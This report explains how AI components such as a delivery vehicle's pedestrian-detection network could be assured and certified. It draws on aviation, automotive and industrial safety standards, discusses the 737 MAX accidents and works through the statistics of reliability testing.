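# Staged assurance and certification of AI systems: the order of dependability, security and safety tests

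## What do dependability, security and safety mean for an AI system?

Assuring an AI system means giving people good grounds to trust it with a task. When the task can hurt someone, as driving or dosing a patient can, assurance has three parts: testing whether the AI component performs its function reliably, checking whether the system withstands attack, and having someone with the authority decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. Staged schemes put these parts in order, and the order that first comes to mind is dependability, then security, then safety. Whether that order makes sense depends a good deal on what the three words mean, and engineers in different fields define them differently.

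The example throughout is an invented delivery vehicle, a small, electric, driverless one that carries parcels along town streets. Its camera feeds a neural network, a program that engineers trained on labelled images instead of writing its rules by hand. The network marks pedestrians, and when it reports one in the vehicle's path, a conventional program triggers the brakes. The manufacturer specifies the streets, speeds and weather in which the vehicle may run (its operational design domain) and sends it software updates by radio. The network is clearly the weakest part. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that an autonomous vehicle builds its model of the world with machine-learned perception. They set out the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of that perception.

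### Dependability, wide and narrow

The classical definitions go back to a joint committee that two professional bodies formed in 1980. Its work led to a paper of 2004 in which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". They added a version with a criterion in it: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Under dependability they put five attributes:

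- availability, readiness for correct service;
- reliability, continuity of correct service;
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment;
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations;
- maintainability, the ability to undergo repair and modification.

Security combines two of the five attributes, availability and integrity, with confidentiality, which is the absence of unauthorised disclosure. It also requires that only authorised people may use or alter the system. The attributes can conflict. For example, a delivery vehicle that brakes for every shadow puts few pedestrians at risk but is too slow to deliver many parcels.

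The same paper describes how faults lead to errors and errors lead to failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure is a departure from correct service that reaches the user. One component's failure is a fault for any component that depends on it. If fog makes the network miss a pedestrian, the network's failure gives the braking program bad input, and the vehicle fails too unless something else catches the mistake. An attacker who alters the camera image can start the same chain, since Avižienis and colleagues class an attack as a malicious external fault. Accidents and attacks can therefore cause the same braking failure, which suggests that it will be hard to deal with them in separate stages.

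Under these definitions, "dependability first, safety last" doesn't make sense, because safety is part of dependability and nobody can finish dependability before starting on safety. The phrase needs a narrower definition of dependability, such as the one used in machine learning. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) treats dependability as a unit-level concept, safety as a system-level concept, and security as a concern at both levels. In this taxonomy, a dependable model makes few prediction errors in its intended conditions, even when those conditions drift away from the training data.

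A model's errors can be sorted into three types. Generalisation error is the probability of a wrong answer on a new example from the same source as the training data, written R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] for a model h, an input x and its correct label y. Engineers cannot compute it because they do not know the full distribution of examples, so they estimate it from the error rate on a test set kept out of training. Distributional error is the extra error that appears when the conditions of use differ from those of training, for example when a network trained on summer streets is used in snow. Adversarial error comes from inputs crafted to fool the model.

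Mohseni and colleagues treat all three kinds of error as failures of dependability. This report assigns adversarial error to security instead, because that makes the order of tests clearer to discuss. From here on, *dependability testing* means testing whether an AI component performs its function reliably and robustly in its intended conditions, with no attacker present. Some sources use dependability in a wider sense. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, follow the classical tradition and apply the term to the whole system.

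NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework for AI, takes its definitions of reliability and robustness from ISO, the international standards body. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions, and robustness is the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. In the chapter's diagram, "valid and reliable" forms the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety and security. NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition, but it also advises developers to start on safety as early as possible, in planning and design, so the diagram does not set the order of work. A vehicle with an unreliable pedestrian detector isn't safe, but engineers don't have to finish testing the detector before they consider who might get hurt.

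### Which way the harm runs

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, from security, which concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. If a delivery vehicle hits a pedestrian, that is a safety matter, while a stranger getting into its update link is a security matter, even if the vehicle never moves. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and observes that one kind of harm can lead to the other. For example, the stranger may use the update link to switch off the braking.

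Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead separate the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. This test usually agrees with the one based on the direction of harm, but they differ on misuse. Suppose the vehicle's operator, with a valid password, sends it into a crowd. The direction test makes this a safety matter because the system harms people around it, while the intent test seems to make it a security matter because the harm was deliberate. For certification, it seems best to count the case as both. *Security validation* here means checking that a system withstands deliberate attack, misuse and unauthorised access, so the security team should test what the operator did. *Safety* means that the risk of harm to people and surroundings is acceptable, whatever the cause, so the safety assessment should include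 it too.

Public usage is looser than either. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* counts preventing malicious use as part of AI safety. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Zhao's (2026) *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same") opens with this renaming because the change would hardly show in Chinese technical writing, which uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

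### Safety belongs to a system in use

The things a neural network could help to harm are all outside it, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby insist that safety makes sense only in relation to an environment. If engineers put the same pedestrian detector in a vehicle that crawls around a fenced depot and in another that passes a school at speed, both copies miss the same share of pedestrians on the same test set, but the risk is quite different. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) treats the accuracy of a sensor as a property of a component, to which engineers can attach a number and an uncertainty, while safety has little meaning outside a system.

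Aviation law works on the same principle. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but does not certify software separately. It considers a program only as part of a particular function of a particular airplane.

In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) contrast "safe AI" with "safe use of AI" and argue firmly for safe use. They say regulators should look at the deployed system and its context, and engineers should check the AI component from outside while it runs. Component quality still matters. They compare software with the metal in an aircraft part. Builders want good metal whatever the part is for, and they want disciplined coding, static analysis and testing whatever the software is for. But Bloomfield and Rushby complain that much of the discussion of AI assurance goes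 no further than component quality.

The argument applies best to a system like the delivery vehicle, which has one job on known streets. It fits a general-purpose language model less well. Such a model has no fixed environment to analyse, and some of its hazards, such as help with a biological weapon, come from its capabilities rather than from a malfunction. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge both difficulties, but they do not think either is a reason to look for safety in the model itself.

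### The vocabulary of checking and approving

*Testing* means running a system, or part of it, and judging the output. For example, engineers replay recorded street crossings through the network and count the pedestrians it misses. *Verification* is any check that a system meets its specification, including checks that don't involve running it, such as code inspection or mathematical proof. If the specification sets a time limit for the brakes to engage after a detection, measuring that time is verification.

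*Validation* means checking whether the specification is the right one for the intended use. If a requirement covers walking adults but omits wheelchair users, a system could pass every verification and the requirement would still be wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification; investigators have attributed them all to the validation of requirements. In the fatal 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. The term is also used more broadly. The ISO definition that NIST quotes refers to objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific use, and "security validation" follows that sense.

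*Assurance* is justified confidence in a claim about a system, and also the work of producing evidence for it. The top claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which deals with US defence, is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within its defined scope and throughout its lifecycle. Tests alone are rarely enough to justify such a broad claim. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) list the design, the development process, prior experience and formal analysis as further sources of evidence. For the delivery vehicle, this evidence might include logs from an earlier model or records of how people checked the labels on the training images.

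*Safety certification* is a formal decision by an authorized body that the risk of harm in a stated use is acceptable. The FAA makes this decision about an airplane, but a manufacturer that announces good test results has not certified its product. *Conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a product meets a legal or technical requirement. Depending on the rules, the manufacturer may do it alone or must go to a third party. An inspector who confirms that the delivery vehicle stops within the distance set by a braking standard has assessed its conformity on that point, but has not determined whether the vehicle is safe on the streets where it operates.

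A certification decision is usually supported by a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is one kind of assurance case, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe as claims that an argument justifies from evidence. The top claim in the vehicle's safety case might be that the risk to pedestrians on its routes is acceptable. The narrower claims below it would be that the network finds pedestrians often enough, that the brakes stop the vehicle in time, and that nobody can tamper with the software. Dependability tests provide evidence for the claim about the network, and security validation provides evidence for the claim about tampering. The argument therefore cannot be complete until both sets of results are in, although its author can outline it at the start and leave gaps for the evidence.

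A *defeater* is a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim in the safety case. Zhao gives an example that applies to the delivery vehicle. The safety case for an autonomous vehicle claims that the system has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario its developers identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on over-the-air updates and installs software that changes the perception system's thresholds. This security threat undermines the safety claim. Zhao worries that reviewers who use a single word for both security and safety might recheck the list of hazards and never ask for evidence about the signatures.

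### Stages, layers and assurance levels

Proposals for certifying AI are full of "levels", and the word hides three different things.

A *stage* is a step that must be complete before the next begins. Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into development and use, separated by a decision that the system has passed its acceptance tests. The delivery vehicle's trials on a closed track are a stage if a rule bars it from public streets until it has finished them.

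A *layer* is a part of what people assess: the network, the vehicle around it, or the daily operation with its staff and update servers. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a modular scheme that can connect layers. A manufacturer builds its assurance case on those of its suppliers, so the vehicle maker's argument includes the camera maker's. A layer is not tied to a point in time. Engineers may return to the network after they have examined the vehicle, and they must do so whenever the network is updated.

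An *assurance level* is a grade of rigour or confidence. Conventional software standards set such grades, and Mohseni and colleagues give the example of test coverage. Depending on the grade, testers must show that their tests ran every statement in the program, took every branch, or met a stricter criterion covering the separate conditions within each decision. A higher grade requires more evidence about the same program at the same point in its development. Such grades partly make up for a gap in theory. In 2004 Avižienis and colleagues reported that there was no widely accepted basis for calculating probabilities for some properties, including safety against accidental design faults and security against intentional ones. Assessors therefore examined the development process closely and sometimes graded the system on it.

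The choice of grade depends on the harm a system could cause. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify and quantify its hazards, then derive how much dependability and assurance it needs. For the delivery vehicle, engineers can't set a limit on how many pedestrians the network may miss until they have done a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm, to establish what a miss would do at those speeds and on those streets. Some of the safety work therefore has to come before the dependability tests, even in a scheme where the safety certificate comes last.

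## In what order are conventional safety-critical software and hardware assured?

Aircraft manufacturers start with safety. Before they design a system, they work out what would happen if its function failed, which determines how much evidence they will need about the software and hardware. In their outline of the process, Bloomfield and Rushby mention an autopilot's altitude-hold mode, which keeps an airplane at a height the pilots have chosen. They give a typical hazard for such a system as an uncommanded pitch down, in which the nose drops although no pilot wanted to descend.

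### From a failure to a number

The first step is a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers consider what would happen if each function of the airplane stopped or misbehaved. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for the class of airplanes that includes airliners, the FAA advises manufacturers to do this assessment early in the design and update it as the design develops. Engineers can do it before any code exists because it deals with what the system does, not how it will be built.

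If altitude hold stops working in cruise, the pilots hold altitude by hand, which adds a little to their workload. An uncommanded pitch down is worse, and close to the ground it may leave no time to recover. Engineers consider what makes each effect more or less severe, such as the weather, the phase of flight, and whether the crew can recognise the problem and act in time. They also consider combinations of failures, since failures that are minor or major individually can be catastrophic together.

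Each failure condition then goes into one of five severity classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic condition would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the airplane. The manufacturer must show that no single failure can cause it, however unlikely that failure is, and that the condition's average probability is on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. To get the average, engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the whole life of every airplane of the type by the total hours those airplanes will fly.

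The one-in-a-billion figure has a rough origin. In the 1960s, the British authority that certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from hazards in the design of systems. All such hazards together should therefore stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

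10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA has kept this value because airplanes designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. It doesn't treat the number as a forecast of accident rates, and it doesn't accept a design on the calculation alone. If experience indicates that a catastrophic condition can happen, the FAA won't accept the design even if the computed probability is below the limit.

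### From the number to the code

Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in it produces the same wrong output whenever the same inputs and internal state recur, so it has no failure rate in the sense that a pump does. Engineers used to find design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA still allows that for simple systems, but complex ones have too many states to test. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that running the finished autopilot long enough to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take around 115,000 years. Manufacturers therefore rely on *development assurance*, planned work throughout development to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous when the possible outcome of a failure is worse.

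SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes two guidelines for organising this. ARP4761 covers safety assessment methods, and ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. According to LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, ARP4754 requires the functional hazard assessment before system development begins. The assessment sets an assurance level, which the manufacturer passes down to the subsystems and then to their software and electronics. If the pitch down is catastrophic and the altitude-hold software could cause it, the software starts at the highest level, A.

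The standard for the software itself is DO-178C, from RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, trace it to a first edition of 1982. A complete rewrite in 1992 expanded the set of software levels, and the current edition dates from 2011. A software level depends on the worst effect the software could have on an aircraft if it misbehaved, and each level has its own list of objectives. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, expects applicants who use the standard to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

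| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 or 63 |
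| Minor | Slightly heavier crew workload | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | no limit | E | 0 |

Rapita Systems, another tool vendor, gives a count of 62 for level C, while *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA paper by Holloway, gives 63. The two sources agree on the other levels.

Holloway also sorted the objectives by what they contribute. In his preliminary count, 21 of the 71 objectives at level A bear directly on whether the software is correct, 36 on how much confidence anyone can have in its correctness, and 14 set the context. At level D the numbers are 8, 10 and 8, so moving from D to A adds twice as many confidence objectives as correctness objectives. Rapita Systems counts 33 objectives at level A that require independence, roughly a check by someone other than the author, compared with 5 at level D.

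For the altitude-hold software, at level A, the manufacturer and the authority first agree on a plan for showing compliance. Software engineers then turn the system requirement, to hold the selected altitude within a set number of feet, into high-level software requirements. They break these down into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. Reviewers check each product against the one it came from. They also trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) points out that code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works properly.

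Hazard analysis comes first, but it continues as long as the design keeps changing. Programmers sometimes need to add a requirement they weren't given, such as to filter out a sudden jump in the altitude reading. DO-178C makes them report this to the safety engineers, because the filter could create a hazard by hiding a real descent. In a larger example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who add a fire suppression system to protect the electronics must then analyse what happens if that system fails.

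Testers run the compiled program on the flight computer, or one like it, with test cases drawn from the requirements, including abnormal inputs. Then they check the tests by measuring structural coverage, whose grades the first section described. If the test cases never run some part of the code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Level C requires every statement to run, and level B requires every decision to go each way. Level A also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If altitude hold disengages when the pilot pushes the controls *or* the sensors disagree, the tests must show that either event alone is enough. Holloway notes that software may be perfectly correct even if the tests missed some statements, but full coverage justifies more confidence in it.

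The manufacturer then combines the software and hardware evidence in a safety assessment of the installed system, with ground, simulator or flight tests where the analysis needs support. In the last step, the authority approves the airplane, and the software only as part of it, but it will have been in discussion with the manufacturer since the first plan.

### Hardware, cars and industrial plants

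Like software, hardware can contain design mistakes, but it also breaks. The autopilot's computer has to survive vibration, heat from nearby equipment, leaking fluids, changes in electrical power and electromagnetic interference. Engineers use the standard environmental tests in RTCA's DO-160 to qualify equipment for installation. The FAA expects conditions on board to be no harsher than those in which the equipment qualified.

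DO-254, the hardware companion to DO-178C, covers design mistakes in electronics. It matters most for custom and programmable chips, whose logic can be as hard to test exhaustively as a program. As with DO-178C, the safety assessment first sets an assurance level, and engineers then write requirements and verify the design against them.

Random breakdowns do have rates, and engineers can calculate with them. They may work upwards from each part, considering how it could fail and what that would do to the airplane, or downwards from a failure condition through a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose a monitor is meant to disconnect the autopilot when it pitches the nose down, and suppose the monitor can fail without anyone noticing. If it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the chance that it is already dead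 when the crew needs it is at most about 10⁻³. The autopilot fault may then occur no more than about once in a million hours:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ per hour = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The FAA accepts such an arrangement only if the manufacturer first shows that adding more fault tolerance, such as a way to detect the failed monitor, would be impractical. The multiplication also assumes that the two failures are independent, so engineers look for causes that could produce both, such as a fire, a burst tyre, or the same design error in the autopilot and the monitor.

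Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which begins with a definition of the item under study and a hazard analysis. For the delivery vehicle, the item might be the braking system. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in the situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. The ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. At ASIL D, the strictest, the standard sets three targets for random hardware failures:

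- The *single-point fault metric* must be at least 99%. Of the total failure rate of the safety-related parts, at most 1% may come from faults that lead straight to the hazard with nothing to catch them.
- The *latent-fault metric* must be at least 90%. Of the rest of the failure rate, at most 10% may come from faults that stay hidden and become dangerous when a second fault occurs.
- The overall rate of random hardware failures that violate the safety goal must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

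If the safety-related parts of a brake controller together fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour, 1% of that rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. A controller that only just reached 99% on the first target would therefore already be at the limit set by the third. None of these figures covers software mistakes, for which ISO 26262 relies on development methods that get stricter as the ASIL rises.

ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which are assigned to safety functions rather than devices. For a function that rarely acts, such as an emergency shut-off, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed. The range is 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ at SIL 1 and falls by a factor of ten with each level, reaching 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, the level limits the rate of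 dangerous failure. The range is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour at SIL 4.

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would reach a dangerous level once every ten years without a shut-off, and the operator can tolerate one rupture every 20,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in SIL 3.

These industries all begin and end with safety work. They start with a hazard analysis, which sets how much evidence each component needs, and finish with a judgement on the whole system. In between, they test components, which is the closest equivalent to dependability testing. This sequence largely leaves out attackers. The FAA excludes sabotage from its definition of an external event, and aviation handles security in separate standards.

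### Has certified software ever crashed an airliner?

The method has a very good reputation. Levy and Perl (2026) state in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Holloway made much the same claim about fatal accidents and software errors when DO-178C was new. He added that software had prevented accidents through ground-proximity warning systems, which had nearly eliminated crashes in which a working airplane flies into terrain.

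The claim seems to hold for crashes, but it does not cover injuries that happen without one. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 in cruise twice pitched nose-down without a pilot command, injuring more than a hundred people. Australian investigators traced this to false data from a sensor unit and a limitation in how the flight-control software processed the data. The flight is not a counterexample because the crew landed safely, but certified software clearly contributed to the injuries.

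The claim also depends on what counts as a software failure, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the hardest case. Crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 killed 346 people. On both flights, a single sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS, the automatic function mentioned in the first section, was designed to push the nose down when that angle was too high. It did so repeatedly, and the crews lost control. The software largely did what its specification required, given the false reading.

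Official investigators found the main weaknesses earlier in the process. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's hazard assessment had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the resulting movement and counter it with the trim controls. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the several alerts that a failed sensor would trigger at the same time, and the crews in the accidents did not react as assumed. Indonesia's accident investigators also criticised the assumptions about pilot response and the reliance on one sensor.

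The severity rating determined which requirements the design had to meet. A major condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 hours, and the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so a design that depended on one sensor could pass. If Boeing had rated the condition as catastrophic, the same design should have been rejected before anyone reviewed the code.

DO-178C does not establish that the system requirements are valid. Holloway shows that the standard treats correct software as safe software, which works only if those requirements are valid. Holloway and Graydon likewise list the standard's reliance on a separate safety process, and on the system requirements it receives, among their main observations about it. So when an airplane crashes because its software did what someone wrongly specified, investigators blame the requirements, and the crash does not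 count against DO-178. The standard's record therefore depends partly on how failures are classified. It is still good evidence that engineers know how to make conventional code match its specification, but writing the right specification is harder.

In a 2020 law, the US Congress directed the FAA to make manufacturers document certain failure modes and how quickly pilots would respond to them. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance implementing this requirement, if a design's safety depends on the crew noticing something and acting, the manufacturer should verify that the indication appears and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time.

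### Where the method fails for a learned model

Much of the process suits the delivery vehicle well. Its engineers can define its streets and speeds, work out what happens if it fails to brake, and qualify its camera for heat and vibration. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the neural network causes difficulty in system specification and verification, because both depend on knowing how a component works, and nobody understands learned components in enough detail.

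Requirements are the first part of the conventional process to break down for a neural network. Engineers can write a high-level requirement, for example that in daylight the network must detect pedestrians up to 40 metres away and miss no more than a stated share of them. But they can't write the low-level requirements from which a programmer could produce the code, because nobody can list the arrangements of pixels that make up a pedestrian. Labelled training images take the place of those low-level requirements. Gaps are much harder to spot in a million images than in a written specification, where a reviewer could notice that wheelchair users are never mentioned. No collection of images can include every way a person might look in the street.

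Without low-level requirements, engineers can't trace requirements through to code. Zietsman, who is promoting his own framework for AI governance documents, quotes a report on neural networks in aviation as saying that the link between requirements and implementation becomes "statistical rather than deterministic". For the delivery vehicle, the main problem is that training adjusts millions of numerical weights together, so no engineer can name the requirement that a given weight serves. Zietsman puts part of the blame on models that give different answers to the same input. Many chatbots do this, but the vehicle's network can give the same answer to the same image every time.

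This also removes a safeguard that Bloomfield and Rushby describe in conventional assurance, where engineers must show that any part of the implementation that doesn't come from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. A programmer can find and examine an unused library routine, but a neural network's wanted and unwanted behaviour come from the same weights, so there is no leftover part to isolate. Updating a network by retraining may also change all the weights at once, which leaves reviewers without a short list of altered lines to check. The Military & Aerospace Electronics article *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes retraining as a certification question that researchers are still working on.

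Structural coverage also fails for neural networks, because it is too easy to achieve. The program that runs a typical network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, performed in the same order for every image, so a single picture of an empty street may run every statement. Testers could then report full statement coverage without having shown the network a pedestrian. Measures designed for written code don't cover the weights, which determine the network's important decisions. Testers can instead count how many of the network's artificial neurons respond during the tests, but no requirement is attached to an individual neuron, so an inactive one doesn't show which situation the testers missed.

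The safety engineers can therefore still set a limit on how often the vehicle may miss a pedestrian, but they can't show by inspecting the network that it stays within that limit. As one remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard, a simpler component that checks the network from outside and that engineers can assure by conventional means. Most of the evidence about the network itself has to come from running it and counting its mistakes.

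## How much can dependability testing of an AI model show?

Engineers can run a neural network and count its mistakes to show that it fails less than once in ten thousand tries. This kind of test can't show that it meets the limit for a catastrophic failure on an airliner, less than once in a billion hours, because the test would take longer than a lifetime. Even the first claim is valid only if the tests resemble real use, and a low error rate does not necessarily mean few accidents.

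The delivery vehicle's network gives the same answer to the same image every time, but it still has a failure probability. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that inputs reach a program in an unpredictable sequence, so its failures occur at random. On a town street, nobody can predict who will step off the kerb, what they will be wearing or what the light will be like.

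### Thirty thousand pedestrians

Suppose the hazard analysis allows the network to miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. The testers count encounters. Each encounter is one occasion when a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path, and the network misses if it doesn't report the person in time to brake. If the probability of a miss is p, the network gets through one encounter with probability 1 − p, and through n independent encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers choose a small number α, the risk they will take of passing a network at the limit by luck, and solve for n:

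(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 1 in 10,000 and α is 5%, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 encounters without a miss. For small p and the same α, n is close to 3/p. Testers who want 99% confidence instead of 95% need about 46,000 encounters.

The 95% means that a network exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty, and a worse one less often. The probability that the tested network is good enough is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the testers knew about the network beforehand.

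Good networks can fail the test too. A network that misses 1 pedestrian in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. A manufacturer therefore needs either a network far better than the limit or a longer test that allows a few misses. The table shows how many encounters the test needs for each number of misses allowed, at 95% confidence.

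| Misses observed | Miss rate supported by 30,000 encounters | Encounters needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 6,300 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,800 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,900 | 77,500 |

The testers have to choose the length of the test before they start. If they plan for 30,000 encounters and extend the test to 47,400 only when they see one miss, a bad network gets a second chance to pass, and the risk of passing a network at the limit rises from 5% to almost 8%.

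They might instead retrain the network on the pedestrian it missed and carry on counting. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why this is unsafe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be. The only way they see to rule that out is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The count should therefore go back to zero after retraining.

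These numbers are achievable for modest targets. The tank shut-off in the previous section is allowed to fail once in 2,000 demands, and about 6,000 demands without a failure would support that target at 95% confidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he thinks they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

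### A billion hours

For a system that runs continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to α gives the length of the test:

t = −ln(α) / λ

Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate 115,000 years for an autopilot, but that corresponds to one billion hours, which gives only 63% confidence. A fleet of 10,000 delivery vehicles running day and night would need 34 years to reach three billion hours, without a failure or a software update.

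Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, and one failure is not enough to tell a good system from a bad one. Waiting for three failures would take 342 years, but the engineers would then seldom mistake a system ten times worse for a good one.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after watching it work. After t hours without a failure, the observer's probability of a further s hours without one is t/(t + s). An observer who has seen a thousand hours without failure should therefore give even odds to another thousand, and would have to watch for a billion hours to give even odds to a billion more. An observer who already trusts the program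 needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the earlier trust. In one of their examples, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to finish with even odds on a million must already more or less believe, before testing, that the program will achieve the million.

A manufacturer might try to justify that trust by pointing to its record. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh product will be unsuccessful, even if it closely resembles the others. Trust is harder still to justify for neural networks. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note that assessors of conventional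 software can sometimes consider it possible that a program is perfect. They doubt that anyone can do so for a neural network, because its failures are too easy to find, and they recommend pairing the network with a monitor.

The safety target for road deaths is less strict than aviation's, but testing against it still takes a long time. Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. If human drivers have, as a rough illustration, one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a developer would need about 300 million miles without one to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

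Engineers have tried to shorten the wait by removing bugs during the test and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experiment on six programs. They found that removing the last bug on the way to the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini show the same slowdown in a command and control system, where the mean time to failure improved by a factor of 3.6 while the total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. Progress slows because testing finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. Similarly, a pedestrian detector probably learns to recognise adults on pavements long before it learns to recognise people in carnival costumes.

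Developers can also build several versions of a system and let them vote, which helps most when the versions fail on different inputs. If three networks failed independently, they would almost never all miss the same pedestrian. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect from independent versions. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are hard for every version. For example, fog that hides a pedestrian from one network will often hide them from the other two.

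Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could demonstrate even their strict target in just over a year. A pedestrian detector has some of this advantage, because engineers can replay recordings on many computers at once. However, they can't replay an encounter that no camera has recorded, and someone has to check the detector's answers. Simulators can supply more encounters, but Bensalem and colleagues caution that photo-realistic images aren't necessarily realistic.

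According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for safety validation at SIL 4, but another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### What the count takes for granted

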